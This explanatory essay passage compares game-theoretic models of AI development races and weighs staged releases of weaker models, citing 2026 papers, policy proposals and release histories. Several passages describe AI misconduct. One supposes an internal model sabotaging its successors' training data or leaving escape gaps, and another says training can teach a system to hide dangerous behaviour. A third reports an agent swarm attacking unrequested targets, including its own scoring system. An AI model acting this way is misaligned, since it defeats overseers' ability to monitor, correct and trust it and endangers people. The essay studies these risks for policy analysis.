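Racers have a reason to wait if reaching the top knowledge level makes the technology perfectly safe. In another variant, Stafford and colleagues remove that perfect safety, so deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries the full risk at the top level, as it does at the others. The results are largely similar. Once a racer has reached the top level, the total risk still rises and then falls as the strongest version becomes more dangerous. A large gap is the most dangerous position when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest when either is low.

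The earlier conclusion about fallbacks is less robust. It compared the weaker version with waiting, and waiting carried no risk because the racers would eventually master the technology. Suppose instead that the first racer to master it still has a chance *r* of causing a disaster when it deploys, and otherwise wins. Waiting then withstands the temptation of another version only if that version's total risk is at least

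*e*/2 + *r*(1 − *e*/2).

The table applies this to the tied example, with enmity at 0.3 and single-attempt risks of 25% and 5%.

| Risk that remains after mastery (*r*) | Total risk without the fallback | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% (both wait) | 10% |
| 5% | 5% (both wait) | 10% |
| 12% | 12% (both wait) | 10% |
| 15% | 26% (both deploy the strongest version) | 10% |

The fallback does harm here only if the mature technology would be safer than repeated attempts with the weaker version. If more than 10% of the risk can never be removed, the fallback helps. Whether a weaker version helps or does harm therefore depends partly on how safe the technology can ever become, which racers are unlikely to know in advance.

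### A pause that leaves the danger in place

The main model also assumes that only an attempt to deploy can go wrong, so waiting is safe. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they wrote after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI developers to slow down.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A disaster can strike only while the frontier, meaning the leading firm's capability, is above a safety threshold that represents the state of safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and neither firm ever wins outright. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

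A firm that pauses above the threshold keeps the capability it has built, and the danger continues until safety catches up. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same economists, instead assumes that the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it.

| Model | Source of the danger | What a pause by both sides does |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Attempts to deploy | Removes the danger until somebody deploys |
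| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Advancing the frontier | Ends the danger, while profits continue |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A frontier above the safety threshold | Leaves the danger in place until safety catches up |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a while but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When firms are level, they race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race.

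The conditions for each strategy are easiest to derive when disasters occur at a constant rate λ (lambda) anywhere above the threshold. If tied firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. If they pace by both keeping to the threshold, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but with no risk of disaster. Racing together is therefore more profitable than pacing together only if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β).

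A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses the same growth of its own but isn't spared any of its rival's progress, so the loss is (1 − *g*)α. It can also reduce the danger only if it is the leader, since otherwise its rival sets the frontier. This gives three regions:

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria | In an example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
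| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

When the danger grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may already be too far ahead of safety for it to help. At a constant disaster rate of 0.9 in the example, tied firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. A pause of that length carries about an 11% chance of disaster. If the firms are any further ahead, both do better to keep racing, and racing forever ends in disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a racer never reaches such a point, because it can always stop and wait safely, however reckless it has been.

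### Selling a weaker version while holding a stronger one

In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can deploy each advance only after a fixed lag, and that its rival cannot see the advance until then. Only deployed technology earns profits or creates danger. A firm that breaks from a shared pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead the rival can never close.

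In the middle region, where pacing and racing are both possible, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing survives in the same example, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column shows how much a racing firm's profit would grow from its own progress during that lag.

| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Equivalent growth in profit |
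|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 101% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |

Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the rate is below 0.5. If it is 1 or higher, the danger alone deters them, so they can sustain pacing at every lag. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the technology is moderately dangerous.

A developer that sells a weaker version while keeping a stronger one in-house is in a similar position. Rivals can learn little from its public product about what it could release next month. They may reasonably suspect a hidden lead, and may race because of that suspicion even if the developer is holding back in good faith. The weaker release still lowers the immediate danger in this extension, because the stronger version isn't in use.

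Releasing a weaker system first doesn't reduce the danger in the main version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the most capable system creates the risk whether or not anyone can buy it. The release changes only the developer's income. This version is closer to the truth if systems can do serious harm before release. Some unreleased AI models were involved in incidents in 2026, and a developer that uses its strongest model for its own research has in effect deployed it, whatever it sells to the public.

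Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as METR access to follow their research. Rivals would then spend less time guessing about a firm's progress, and the firm would not have to release its system any sooner. By the same reasoning, a rule that makes developers wait some months before releasing a finished system could weaken restraint unless it also makes them disclose the system.

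### When the cost of disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that how severe a disaster would be has no effect on racers' decision to deploy first, even if the harm is very great. This working paper, first circulated in December 2025, is about a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

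In Tan's model, the technology is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and works safely with probability π (pi). Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If it works, the player that deployed second, or not at all, receives a share *S* of its value. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The payoffs from the two positions contain the same term for disaster, (1 − π)*D*, which cancels when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad a disaster would be.

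Suppose, for illustration, that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the technology is worth 30, deploying it costs 10, and it is safe 80% of the time.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from letting the rival deploy first | Payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 0 |

Deploying first is always worth 14 more than letting the rival deploy first. In the last two rows, the player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". If the harm from a disaster is 100, the region covers technologies worth between 12.5 and 37.5. If the harm is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that above a critical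 number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's comparison omits the last column of the table. Each player chooses only between deploying and letting its rival deploy, which would be equally dangerous. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. In that case, the cost of disaster does raise the threshold for a first strike. The difference comes entirely from what a player expects to happen if it holds back. With *S* at 0, the first-strike threshold is exactly the upper limit of the suicide region.

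### Why the cost of disaster deters in the main model

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, if one racer holds back, its rival may too, and one of them may eventually master the technology without a disaster. An early attempt adds a risk that nobody would otherwise have taken, so the worse a disaster would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the tied example, making a disaster 1.5 times as bad has the same effect as lowering enmity from 0.3 to 0.2, which is just enough to make waiting an equilibrium.

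Tan's cancellation does appear in one part of that model, where progress is very slow and a racer is sure that its rival will keep deploying the strongest version. Matching the rival is then better than waiting by 0.105, however severe a disaster would be. As with the weaker version earlier, holding back alone doesn't lower the total risk, so the racer can only affect who wins.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what a racer should expect its rival to do. Tan argues that in a race already under way, a rival's acceleration is the default and not something to deter. Tan's evidence is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about the dangers. But their leaders might have sped up because they thought the danger was small, in which case the threat of disaster could still restrain them once they took it seriously.

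Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take that view. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and maximise safety. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning but doesn't reduce it to zero. They find four possible outcomes, which depend on how costly a catastrophe is and how far apart the states are:

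- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if each could trust the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Both pause out of self-interest, because a catastrophe would cost far more than victory is worth.

If a catastrophe would do enough harm, a state pauses even when its rival is racing. That harm doesn't cancel out of the decision here, because the two states' choices carry different risks. A careful leader that still wins has prevented the catastrophe its rival might have caused. Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a mutual pause currently look limited, but they cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly see the potential harm as high. This evidence is indirect, since governments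 make the choice, not poll respondents.

Neither paper includes a weaker version, but another of Tan's results suggests how releasing one might affect the race. If a player believes its own technology is safer than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel, and it gains an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals *D* times the difference in safety. In the illustration, a player that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe gains a premium of 10 when *D* is 100. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy a technology of almost any value.

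The same formula applies to a player that deploys a weaker version to stop a rival from deploying a stronger one. If the weaker version is 95% safe and the rival's is 80% safe, the harm a disaster would cause becomes a reason to release the weaker version first. But this works only if the weaker version is good enough to end the race. If the rival can still deploy the stronger version afterwards, releasing the weaker one adds its own risk to the rival's.

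Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make each player post money in advance and forfeit it if the player deploys without an independent safety certificate. This restores some of the private harm that is missing when the disaster is shared. In the illustration, a penalty with an expected cost of 40 would raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits both players together. The second remedy, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize, would have the same effect. Tan concedes that the full penalty would be unaffordable for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still narrow the suicide region.

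### What racers know about each other

Real developers often don't know how advanced their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how this affects the danger. It extends the early race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a racer's performance is its capability minus its safety level.

In the extended model, the state that performs better doesn't always win. Its chance of winning depends on *m*, called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 73% of the time when *m* is 10. Decisiveness is low when research is a matter of luck and high when everyone knows what must be done and is racing to do it first.

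Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability (unknown), each knows only its own (private), or each knows both (public). The unknown case is again never more dangerous than the private one.

When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut their precautions sharply. If decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger and openness lowers the risk, but if decisiveness is high, openness can raise it. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when *m* passes 6.

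However, the harm from openness may be small. When the better performer always wins, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas for these values give a risk of about 49% in both the private and public cases, compared with 20% in the unknown case. Here, knowing one's own position raises the risk much more than knowing the rival's, and no policy can prevent a developer from knowing how good its own technology is.

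The historical cases in the paper show how openness can either restrain a race or start one. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and built up quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. The public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed the United States that it had a close rival and set off a space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

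The model of Stafford and colleagues also implies that openness can backfire, because a racer that learns its rival is ahead may make the attempt that the rival most wants to avoid. In the earlier example with enmity at 0.9 and a 41% risk, a racer at level 1 gambles only if it expects to lose more than about 0.79 by holding back. If it believes its rival is also at level 1 and that both will hold back for now, it expects to lose about 0.68, so it waits. If it learns that its rival has reached level 2, its expected loss rises to 0.88, and it gambles.

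A leader that releases a weaker version first could disclose the stronger version it holds back, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. That would make it easier for an equal rival to trust the leader's restraint, but it could make a frustrated laggard desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter more to the outcome, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care and the loser is often the state that took less care. A leader has most reason to worry about how a laggard will react to disclosure when the laggard's own attempts could cause the disaster.

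### Which conclusions carry over

Only Stafford and colleagues' model lets a racer choose between a stronger and a weaker version of the same technology. In the other models, racers choose their speed, their precautions, or whether to deploy at all. Those models can be used to test the reasoning behind the results about weaker versions, but not the results themselves.

| Conclusion | Models that support it | Where it fails |
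|---|---|---|
| Making a risky choice safer makes it more tempting | Stafford and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh; Tan | In none of these models |
| A costlier disaster encourages restraint | Stafford and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Tan, where the rival will deploy anyway |
| Racers take less risk when losing costs them less | Stafford and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues; Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, in part |
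| Keeping the strongest version unreleased avoids its danger | Stafford and colleagues; the extension with a lag by Fudenberg and Koh | The main model by Fudenberg and Koh |
| Having a weaker fallback can end safe waiting | Stafford and colleagues | When the technology never becomes safe enough |

The exception in the third row is surprising. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a constant disaster rate, a higher β means that a rival's progress hurts more, but it also widens the range in which firms can pace themselves. This is because slowing down together spares each firm more harm from the other's progress. In the other models somebody usually ends up the loser, so a mutual slowdown can't benefit both firms in the same way.

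The first row supports the basic idea of risk compensation. The stronger claim, that compensation can outweigh the safety improvement, still depends mostly on a model with only two versions to choose from.

The last two rows matter most to a developer considering releasing a weaker version first, and they depend on facts about the technology that can't be learned from a race model. If an unreleased system is harmless and the technology will one day be safe, the weaker version's main drawback is that it tempts racers to stop waiting. If the stronger system is already dangerous inside the laboratory, releasing a weaker version doesn't address the main risk. If the technology will remain dangerous even when mature, racers give up less by settling for the weaker version now.

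## What can the first release buy before the second?

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, racers learn at the same rate whether they deploy the weaker version or wait, so the only thing a racer can gain by deploying it is a chance of winning. Developers who release in stages usually hope instead to learn from the first release, or to give other people time to prepare, so that the second release is safer than it would otherwise be.

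### When a first release pays

Suppose a developer would face a disaster risk of *p* if it released its strongest version directly. It could instead release a weaker version first, at a risk of *r*, and use what it learned to lower the strongest version's risk to *q*. The staged plan ends in disaster if the first release causes one, or if it doesn't but the second release does. Its total risk is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*, which is lower than *p* whenever

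*r* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If *p* is 20% and *q* is 12%, the first release lowers the total risk as long as its own risk, *r*, is below about 9%. If *r* is 3%, the total risk is 14.6%. This calculation assumes that a disaster from either release would be equally bad, so a developer could accept a higher *r* if the weaker version would do less damage.

The developer would have to learn a lot from the first release to cut the risk from 20% to 12%. Suppose the 20% is the chance that the strongest version has a fatal flaw. To bring it down to 12%, the first release would have to expose the flaw in 40% of the cases where one exists, and the developer would have to fix it every time.

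The developer might also have learned something by waiting. If several months of laboratory testing would have lowered the risk to 14% anyway, the first release accounts for only the last two percentage points of the reduction. It is then better than waiting only if its own risk is below about 2.3%, so a release with a 3% risk isn't worth making.

Staging has a further disadvantage when there is a rival, because it takes time in which the rival can act. The next table keeps the first release's risk at 3% and assumes that a direct release would leave the rival no time to act.

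| Chance that a rival's hurried release causes a disaster in the interval | Total risk with staging (*q* = 12%) | Highest *q* at which staging still beats direct release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 5% | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| 8% | 21.5% | 10.4% |

Direct release carries a 20% risk, so staging is no longer worthwhile once the rival's contribution to the risk passes about 6.3%. If a direct release wouldn't end the race, the rival remains dangerous either way, and only the extra danger during the interval counts against staging. A developer that waits faces the same rival for the same time. The rival therefore affects the choice between waiting and a first release only if the release changes what the rival does or how much harm it can cause.

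### A head start for defenders

Software security has long relied on a delay of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and usually publishes the flaw 90 days later, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) argues that AI is eroding this head start. Attackers can now use a model to find the same flaw themselves, or to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw within hours. AI developers could restore the head start by controlling who gets a new model, and when.

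Their paper describes a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and commits to one of three policies. It can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. Early access limits only exposure, but it leaves everyone outside the early group with the previous, weaker model.

The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws, in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, meaning a working attack on it. Each player's weekly chance of completing a step depends on their AI model, but AI doesn't speed up installation. Once the exploit works, the attacker does damage every week, but less as more users install the patch.

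Dividing 1 by a step's weekly chance of being completed gives the average number of weeks the step takes. The table adds up these averages for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates for two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Lab's policy | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
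| Both get Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender gets Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the new model, both speed up, but the attacker saves more time and its lead doubles. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

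The full results show the same thing. Losses are measured so that a week of attack on a completely unpatched flaw counts as a loss of 1. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. Keeping the attacker one model behind lowers the losses to 9.5. With two flaws, the lab's best policy for Mythos Preview is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which avoids most of the extra loss that comes from the attacker having the same model.

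The paper's explanation is that the defender has more steps to complete, so equal progress helps the defender less. That alone isn't quite enough, because by the same estimates an attacker using GPT-4o would need 39 weeks on average and a defender only 35. The attacker pulls ahead only with Claude Opus 4.5. The head start matters now because recent models have improved faster at building exploits than at writing and testing patches. If that changed, a public release could help defenders more than attackers.

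The estimates are also uncertain. They come from a panel of five simulated experts, all GPT-5.1 playing different roles, who estimated weekly chances from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random within the panel's range of disagreement, and early access for defenders was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials. But five copies of one model may share mistakes, and the trials can't detect those.

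The 24-week figure is even less certain. The best window falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two, and it shrinks the more delay harms the lab. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the size of that harm, so they chose a value for it. They present the result as a case for early access, not as a precise duration.

The game has only one lab, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work. This is its most important limitation for a race. If a rival released a comparable model to everyone after eight weeks, the head start would end before the average defender had shipped a patch, and users would still need time to install it. A competitor also gives the lab more to lose by waiting, which pushes it towards a shorter window just when defenders can't rely on a longer one.

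A lab can use a short window better by giving early access to partners who can test and ship patches quickly. In the game, the speed of writing and testing patches affects the defender's losses more than any of the attacker's abilities does. Anthropic hoped to choose such partners for Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview.

### Protection against less careful developers

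Some people who worry about advanced AI still want careful developers to release it quickly once they are confident that it is safe. They argue that careful developers together need enough power to contain careless ones, a strategy known as defensive deployment. If all the careful developers held back, careless ones would end up with the strongest systems.

Safe systems could find and close security holes, speed up safety research, and produce demonstrations of danger that persuade other developers to slow down. Governments could use them to look for dangerous projects. If capable and safe systems were already in wide use, a system with harmful goals of its own would also have fewer security holes to exploit and more competition for money and allies.

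In the earlier example, these benefits would lower the risk from the rival. If a first release cut that risk from 8% to 5%, the total risk with staging would fall from 21.5% to 18.9%, making staging better than direct release. This would be true even if the developer learned nothing extra from the first release.

The strategy depends on the developer's confidence being justified. Training can remove dangerous behaviour from a system, but it can also teach the system to hide that behaviour until nobody can stop it. A developer also has to compare the dangers of its own system and its rivals', and it has commercial reasons to judge its own favourably. Tan's "saviour premium", described in the previous section, comes from the same favourable judgement. If every developer considers itself the careful one, they will all release early to protect the world from the others.

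A version weak enough to be clearly safe may be too weak to protect anyone. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, a defender with Opus 4.6 facing an attacker with Mythos Preview would need 13 weeks to ship a patch against an exploit that takes seven weeks. Defensive deployment works best when the released system is stronger than what careless developers and attackers have, so a developer has a reason to release something closer to its strongest version.

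### Evidence from lower-stakes use

A developer can also let people use a model for ordinary tasks before trusting it with a more dangerous task. In late 2026, the dangerous task under discussion was building the next model. AI companies already use their models for parts of this work. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor and people understand little or nothing of how it does so.

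*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for laws that would slow AI development. One of them, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

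Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would require public use throughout. No company could use a model to build its successor until that model had been in public use for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time before release to build safeguards against misuse.

Patel was answering people who think the best internal models are too dangerous to release. According to an Axios report summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI hold that view of their own companies' models. Patel replies that such a model is even less fit to build its successor. Inside a data centre, a model with bad intentions could corrupt later models' training data or leave gaps that let those models escape. A company whose monitoring can't catch a user making a bioweapon shouldn't expect it to catch such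 sabotage.

This is a good argument against trusting a model internally while calling it too dangerous for the public, but it is less convincing as an argument that public release is the smaller risk. Patel says the problems a company must solve to release a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve to build a successor. But some dangers arise only with public release. For example, a model may be too easy to trick into helping a terrorist, which matters much less when only the company's own researchers use it.

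It is also unclear how much a company could learn from 90 days without trouble. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, was largely persuaded by Patel but doubts this part of his argument. The answer depends on how likely public use is to reveal a flaw. In the earlier example, the chance of a fatal flaw is 20%. If public use would reveal such a flaw 40% of the time, a quiet period lowers that chance to 13%. If public use would reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%.

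One of Patel's suggestions makes the lower figure more likely. Patel says it might be sensible for the released model to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it to build their own models. But then the public period would provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves when it does that research, which is what the company needs to know. A company could get some of this evidence by letting a few outside researchers use the model without the restriction.

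A company could also get the evidence without giving anyone outside access to the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. This is the harder comparison from the start of this section, because the risk of a public release must be justified by what the release adds to such testing. It does add a far wider range of users and situations. Patel also expects a public release to alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and to keep the leading company from gathering too much power in private.

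The wait itself would delay AI progress only a little. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day one. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

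A national law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

Patel's proposal also addresses the risk that the second release never comes. Public release requires safeguards, legal work and training for everyday tasks, none of which helps a company build its next model. As progress speeds up, Patel expects the leading companies to keep their best models to themselves. In a passage AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, according to which about a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that continues, the public will keep getting weaker versions while companies use the strongest ones,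 which nobody outside will have tested, for the most dangerous work.

### Could early lessons make the eventual failure worse?

The doomed climber in *AI Safety*, who falls from higher up because someone gave her chalk, suggests a different worry. Lessons from a first release might only postpone disaster until systems are more powerful. The argument has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. The paper suggests counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
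- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

The paper gives three reasons for doubting that safety can keep up with danger. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the danger will sometimes get ahead, and a brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster.

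These reasons don't make failure certain for a developer that stops at some level or masters the technology, but a weaker form of the argument doesn't require certainty. Suppose a weak system is certain to fail, doing 1 unit of harm, and the failure ends development. Better safety lets the developer avoid that failure and build a stronger system whose failure would do 10 units of harm. Safety then increases the expected harm if the stronger system has more than a 10% chance of failing, so the 12% risk in the earlier example would be enough.

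That calculation holds only if the early failure ends development. If developers repair the damage and carry on, the early failure just adds 1 unit of harm, and preventing it is worthwhile. The paper considers this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger.

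The paper replies that losing the village might lead people to take precautions that save the town, and that a trouble-free start might attract funding and bring the final disaster sooner. Both are possible, and the paper concedes that such cases need careful weighing. But the first reply depends on people learning enough from an early failure to prevent a later one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's doubts elsewhere that people can apply such lessons fast enough.

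People seem to learn something from failures far less severe than 10,000 deaths. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that an incident at OpenAI was one of two developments that changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the system scoring their work. Amodei (2026) then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The lesson has led to little restraint so far, if the 14-day waiting period is a fair measure.

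The climber argument can also support a staged release. Releasing a weaker version first is one way to have failures happen when they do less harm. This works only if the version's flaws come to light while it is still weak. Safeguards that keep the first release running smoothly, without showing the developer what problems they are holding back, would act like the climber's chalk and delay the failure until it does more harm.

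### Do early releases speed up rivals?

So far, we have treated the chance that a rival causes a disaster as fixed, except where the first release helped people defend themselves. But a release may also make rivals hurry. It shows them what is possible and may convince them that they are falling behind. If the model is public, their researchers can use it too.

Even a modest increase in the chance that a rival releases during the interval can matter. Suppose the rival's hurried release would be as dangerous as the developer's own direct release, with a 20% chance of disaster. A 25% chance that the rival releases during the interval then adds the 5% risk in the earlier table. If the first release raises that chance above about 31%, staging becomes worse than releasing the strongest version directly. At 40%, the rival adds an 8% risk.

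The evidence that releases speed up rivals is mostly testimony. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, saying that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Amodei's admission has some credibility because it goes against the interests of the company he heads. But it concerns leading in general, not the effect of any one release, and neither writer estimates the size of the effect. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved otherwise. Sputnik did spur on a rival, but it was a public triumph, not a cautious first step.

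A patch can help an attacker in much the same way, by showing where the flaw was. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, the attacker's reliance on shipped patches reaches at most 21% when there is one flaw and 54% when there are two. It disappears if users patch the whole system within a little over two weeks. These results come from a model, but they suggest that the information a release reveals does less harm when defenders can act on it faster than attackers can.

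Amodei argues that a leading company also makes its rivals safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the example, this influence could offset the risk added by hurrying. If rivals became careful enough to lower a hurried release's chance of disaster from 20% to 12.5%, a 40% chance of such a release would again add only a 5% chance of disaster.

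That would be a large improvement, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. He also points out, as Amodei admits, that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. A company could therefore set an example while letting somebody else release first. But it would then have no better model to offer defenders than attackers could already get from the leader.

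## What happened when AI developers released a weaker version first?

The best-known staged release in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write spam and fake news and to impersonate others, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

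The smaller models were weaker versions because a smaller model is less capable at nearly everything. OpenAI and outside researchers spent the nine months studying them. When a team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. Another team showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and it found no strong evidence of misuse.

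Before the nine months were over, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the original. They were able to copy the model because OpenAI had described how it was built, even while withholding the model itself. GPT-2 was also much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so the episode is a better test of the procedure than of the protection it gives.

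### Two models in April 2026

By 2026 the danger was easier to demonstrate. The table lists the main steps Anthropic and OpenAI took that year and classifies them by the four kinds of weaker version from the first section.

| Date | What the developer did | In what sense the release was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Few users |
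| 16 April | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone | Less capable overall, with an attempt to cut cyber ability further, plus safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to partners | Safeguards on Fable 5, few users for Mythos 5 |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, and planned to open it to paying customers within days | Few users, briefly |
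| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers had to make do with earlier models |

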